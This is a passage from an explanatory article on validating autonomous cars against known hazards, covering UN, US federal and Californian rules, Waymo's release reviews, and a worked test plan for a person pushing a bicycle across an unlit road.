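The method behind both texts has five pillars, according to *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023), a guide from the French transport ministry. These are simulation, closed-site tests, open-road tests, an audit and in-service feedback. The guide uses scenarios in all five, and the audit includes a check on whether the manufacturer's set of scenarios is complete. The benchmark is a competent human driver, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

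But the texts contain few fixed tests. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". This suits a technology that changes every few weeks, and no fixed list of tests could cover every city. It also makes the outcome for a known case depend on how hard the authority questions the safety case.

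British officials have already found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks the working papers. Japan has raised the concern that root causes are hard to find in end-to-end models. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, calls the texts the beginning of a framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology, which seems right.

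### Federal and Californian rules

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard specifies how an automated driving system must drive. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on one. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) notes that such a standard must be practicable and objective, with tests that let a manufacturer confirm in advance that its vehicles comply. The agency is working with an SAE engineering-standards body under a three-year, $5 million partnership, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

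Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the transport department's September 2026 strategy still describes an advance notice of proposed rulemaking as forthcoming. A formal proposal and then a rule would have to follow that notice, so binding driving tests are probably years away. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on work zones and on the driving skills a system needs, but comments stay open until July 2027.

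Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. The agency said its newer initiatives, including wider exemptions from existing standards, served its aims better, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

For now, the main federal source of information is an order that requires companies to report crashes. It brought in 517 reports involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. NHTSA says that its contacts with companies under the order had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. But because the order covers crashes, it can miss failures like the one in Atlanta, where a car passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

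Koopman wants federal standards for the riskiest traffic violations, such as those at school buses, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. A road test would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road, and it would give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a car passed and then broke one of the tested rules in traffic. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe.

California goes further with the rules its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes them as the most significant update since 2018. The rules require safety cases, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Developers of light vehicles must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then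 another 50,000 without one, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence that a system can handle a known case. At the assumed rate of one night-time midblock crossing every 200 miles, 50,000 miles include 250 crossings. By the 3/*n* rule, 250 crossings without a failure support only the claim that the system fails in no more than about one crossing in 83.

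Police notices of noncompliance should be more useful. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue one when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notices record violations that cause no crash, but only those an officer sees.

| Rules | Status in late November 2026 | Pass marks for a known case |
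|---|---|---|
| EU regulation of 2022, amended March 2026 | In force; robotaxis still capped at 1,500 a year per type | Set by the approval authority for valet parking |
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Few fixed ones; mostly argued in the safety case |
| US federal performance standard | Work announced; no proposal yet | None |
| California's rules of April 2026 | Adopted, with some parts phased in | Argued in the safety case |

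### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo describes a method broadly similar to the UN's. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed-course driving and public-road driving as the company's three basic types of testing. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company reviews a system's readiness against a set of metrics before approving it. It then monitors whether the cars meet those metrics on the road and acts on any safety problems it finds.

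This monitoring caught the school-bus fault, but the review before the August 2025 release did not, and nobody outside Waymo can tell why. Waymo has not published the score its software must reach at a stopped school bus or a midblock crossing, or how many trials that score is based on. The August release may have passed a weak test, in which case Waymo needs a better one. Or Waymo may not have rerun the test because the change concerned prediction in general, in which case it needs a stricter rule about when to repeat the test.

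Waymo has reasons to keep some of this private, since detailed results would help its competitors. For each known case, it could still publish the pass mark, the number of encounters and the date of the last test without revealing how the software works. An authority that reads the safety case in confidence can check more, but the public then has to trust the authority.

### A test plan for one crossing

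The following plan is for testing how an autonomous car handles a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in the middle of a block. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer would derive its own from its cars, roads and acceptable risk.

The case of a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from an intersection comes from public records. Crash statistics point to such locations. In most states, people who cross midblock have to give way to traffic, but drivers still owe them due care, and someone pushing a bicycle on foot is a pedestrian. The statistics do not count people pushing bicycles separately, so the developer has to estimate from its own recordings how often cars meet them. If its cars will drive unlit roads at up to 20 metres per second (45 mph), the case belongs on the list. If they will not, the software has to keep them off those roads.

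#### Setting the ranges

| Condition | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10, 15 or 20 metres per second |
| Walking speed | 0.8, 1.4 or 2 metres per second |
| Light | Low beams, high beams, or low beams against oncoming headlights |
| Clothing | Black, white, black with reflective strips, or a high-visibility vest |
| Hidden from view | Nothing, the legs, or the whole body until 1 metre from the lane |
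| Direction | From the left or the right |
| Bicycle | On the near or the far side of the person |
| Movement | Steady, pausing at the lane edge, speeding up, or turning back |
| Road surface | Dry or wet |

These values make 10,368 combinations. Several of the values come from failures described earlier, such as the cars that stopped for black clothing but not for reflective strips, and the detectors that missed people whose legs were hidden.

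Setting the ranges requires a decision about speed. Suppose a parked van hides the woman until she is 1 metre from the lane, and she walks at 2 metres per second. She reaches the middle of the lane 1.4 seconds later. Suppose also that a car travelling at 20 metres per second would reach the same point at that moment if it didn't brake. With a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road, it would need to be 1.9 seconds away to stop short of her, so it hits her at about 12 metres per second (27 mph). If it had been travelling at about 12 metres per second when she appeared, it could have stopped in time.

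The developer must decide before testing whether driving past a row of parked vehicles at more than 27 mph counts as a failure. Few human drivers slow to that speed for every parked van on a 45 mph road. A compromise would be to allow impacts at up to 5 metres per second (11 mph) in these runs, which permits an approach at about 14 metres per second (31 mph).

#### Testing perception and prediction separately

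For perception, the developer records 300 staged crossings, varying the place, the person, the bicycle and the clothing as much as possible. A human drives the recording car on a closed road. The software passes a recording only if it keeps one continuous history of the person crossing from 80 metres away to 39 metres. At 20 metres per second, 80 metres leaves room for gentle braking, and 39 metres is the last point at which firm braking can still stop the car in time.

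A detection score would be too lenient, because it does not count the times the software loses a pedestrian's movement history. If the software restarts her history when the car is 45 metres away, it has only 0.3 seconds of movement to work with at 39 metres. She walks about 40 centimetres in that time, which is hard to distinguish from the changing outline of her legs and the wheels.

To test prediction, which doesn't require a car or a track, the developer replays the same 300 crossings with the woman's true positions but changes her label. Each crossing is run with the labels "pedestrian", "bicycle", "vehicle" and "other", and once with the label alternating every few frames. If the planner brakes when the chance of a collision exceeds 2%, the forecast chance must exceed 2% by the time the car is 50 metres away, under every label. Uber's software of March 2018 would have failed with the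 label "other", because it treated such objects as stationary.

An end-to-end model may have no label to falsify, so the developer can alter the recording instead, for instance by removing the bicycle from the images and laser points. The developer then checks that the model still plans to slow down at about the same distance. If the plan changes a lot, the model depends too heavily on a detail that should not matter.

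#### Simulation, track and traffic

In closed-loop simulation, the developer runs all 10,368 combinations with three timings, for a total of 31,104 runs. The timings would put the woman at the near edge, the middle or the far edge of the lane when the car arrived. The simulator should reproduce the gaps and label changes measured in the perception test, because planning with perfect positions is easier than planning on the road. In another 10,368 runs, a person stands beside the road with a bicycle and does not cross.

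The pass mark has to apply to each combination of conditions rather than to the average. A car might hit the woman every time she wears reflective strips, her legs are hidden and headlights shine from behind her. These conditions occur together in only 864 of the 31,104 runs, or one in 36, so if the car passed all the others, its average would still be 97%.

The tester then repeats 60 of the simulated combinations on a track, five times each. Someone outside the development team draws 30 of them at random, and the other 30 are those in which the simulated car stopped with the least room to spare. If the real car starts to brake much later than the simulated one, the simulation results do not count until engineers have explained the difference. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) proposed a similar split for official approval, with most scenarios run in simulation and a small share repeated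 on a track to validate the simulator.

Those 300 runs could not establish a low failure rate by themselves. If outcomes within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs provide only about as much evidence as 100 independent runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above 3%.

The last stage is driving in normal traffic, at first with safety drivers. If a car meets someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road once every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week has 200 such encounters a week and reaches 3,000 in 15 weeks. An encounter counts as a failure if the system forecasts the person's path late or loses their tracking history, even if nobody is hurt, so the developer can find problems without waiting for collisions.

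| Stage | Trials | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Perception on recordings | 300 crossings | No lost history between 80 and 39 metres |
| Prediction with altered labels | 300 crossings, five labellings each | Collision forecast above 2% by 50 metres |
| Closed-loop simulation | 31,104 crossings; 10,368 people who stay put | No avoidable contact; hidden-person impacts at most 5 metres per second; hard braking for at most 1% of those who stay put |
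| Track | 60 combinations, five runs each | Same contact limits; braking starts within 0.2 seconds of the simulation |
| Normal traffic | 3,000 crossings | No late forecast and no lost history |

The developer should write down the pass marks and the number of trials before the first run. A system that fails on average once in 100 independent trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If the team makes small changes that do not help and runs the 300-trial test up to ten times, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. The safety case should therefore include every attempt, including the failed ones.

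### After an incident

When a car fails on the road, the developer should first check whether the situation was already on its list of known situations, or should have been. If it was listed and the car had passed the test for it, the developer needs to fix the test as well as the car.

Engineers can find the failed stage by replaying the incident and correcting one stage at a time. They first give the prediction software the person's true position, history and label. If it now forecasts the crossing, perception was at least partly at fault. If it still doesn't, they supply a correct forecast and check whether the planner brakes. More than one stage may have failed, as in Tempe, so they should keep testing after they find the first fault.

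They then search past drives for the same fault rather than the same scene. In the Tempe case, it would have been useful to search for every time the software discarded the history of a moving object near the car's path, including the times when nothing bad followed. The dates and software versions of the matches also show whether the fault is old or new, which is the question Koopman raises. The search works only if the recordings still exist, and a filter that saves only unusual scenes may have discarded them.

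General danger signals, such as following distance and time to collision, are a weaker substitute. A European Commission presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs tested these two on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from human driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Those scores are good, but following distance applies mainly to vehicles ahead and would not reveal that the software had briefly lost track of a pedestrian.

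An evaluation should test a repair on new encounters, because replaying the original incident shows only that the new software handles one recording, which the engineers have studied for weeks. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 for school buses, for example, the developer needs 3,000 encounters without a failure, in ordinary traffic rather than with staged buses in an empty car park.

Testing the repair requires encounters with the situation, but the developer should keep driverless cars away from it until the repair has passed. Cars with safety drivers can collect the encounters instead. If 100 of them each meet four stopped school buses a day, they collect 3,000 encounters in seven or eight school days. Waymo could have tried this in Austin instead of choosing between full service and none.

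The criteria for restricting service should be set before an incident, when nobody yet knows the consequences of applying them. Koopman asks whether people outside the company should take part in the decision, and suggests a system like the points on a human driver's licence, in which repeated violations lead to a suspension or a smaller operational design domain. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

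A reader of Koopman's essay objects that cars that are much safer overall save lives even if they handle a few situations badly, and that human drivers break traffic rules every day. This objection supports narrow restrictions, such as routing cars around bus stops at school times, rather than unrestricted service before the company has shown that it fixed the fault.

### Testing the people who help the car

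The plan also has to cover remote assistants, since a wrong answer from one of them led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in January 2026. The developer can insert recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' ordinary work without warning, using the same video quality and time pressure as a real request. For school buses, it should count how often assistants say active signals are off separately from the less dangerous error of saying inactive signals are on. To support a claim that assistants make the more dangerous error less than once in 1,000 scenes with active signals, the developer needs about 3,000 such scenes, spread across many assistants and all answered correctly.

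Engineers should also test on a track how the car responds when remote support gives it a wrong answer and when it gets no answer. A well-designed car would stay put as long as its cameras detect flashing lights. British officials have suggested that the UN rules may need new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support fails to arrive. California's SB 1246, signed on 30 September 2026, sets rules for where remote drivers work and how they are licensed, but most of its requirements do not take effect until July 2028.

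### Objections to scenario lists

Publishing a list of test cases encourages developers to tune their software to it. They may do this without intending to cheat, by fixing only the failures the test reveals. The Honda that failed to brake for reflective clothing may be an example.

Testing across wide ranges partly addresses the problem of developers tuning their software to the test, because software that handles every combination in the plan above can, for practical purposes, handle the crossing. The tester can also publish the ranges but keep secret which combinations it will test. A 2020 position paper from IRT SystemX, a French research institute, recommended combining standard tests with more specific ones drawn from the intended use. The EU's valet-parking rules let the authority add scenarios.

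Secret tests fit less easily into American law, under which manufacturers must be able to ensure that their vehicles comply. But federal standards can specify a range of speeds and let the agency test at any point in it, and a driving standard could also set ranges for clothing and light. Manufacturers could still tune their systems to those ranges and neglect what they leave out, such as a person pushing a wheelchair, which is one reason to continue the test in normal traffic.

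Testing known cases, such as bicycles at night, takes engineers' time away from searching for hazards that nobody has imagined. A developer that tested only its list of known cases would neglect half of ISO 21448. But some of these tests also protect against unknown cases. Perception software will usually give an object that nobody has imagined a wrong or unstable label. A car that correctly predicts a woman's path even when its software labels her a vehicle is more likely to handle an object that has no label.

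A pass mark set in advance also limits the testing, because the team knows when to stop. Once the car passes the crossing test, another 10,000 simulated runs of it would add little, and the engineers can start searching for new hazards. Releasing the car before then to look for rarer problems would expose people to a danger the developer already knows about.
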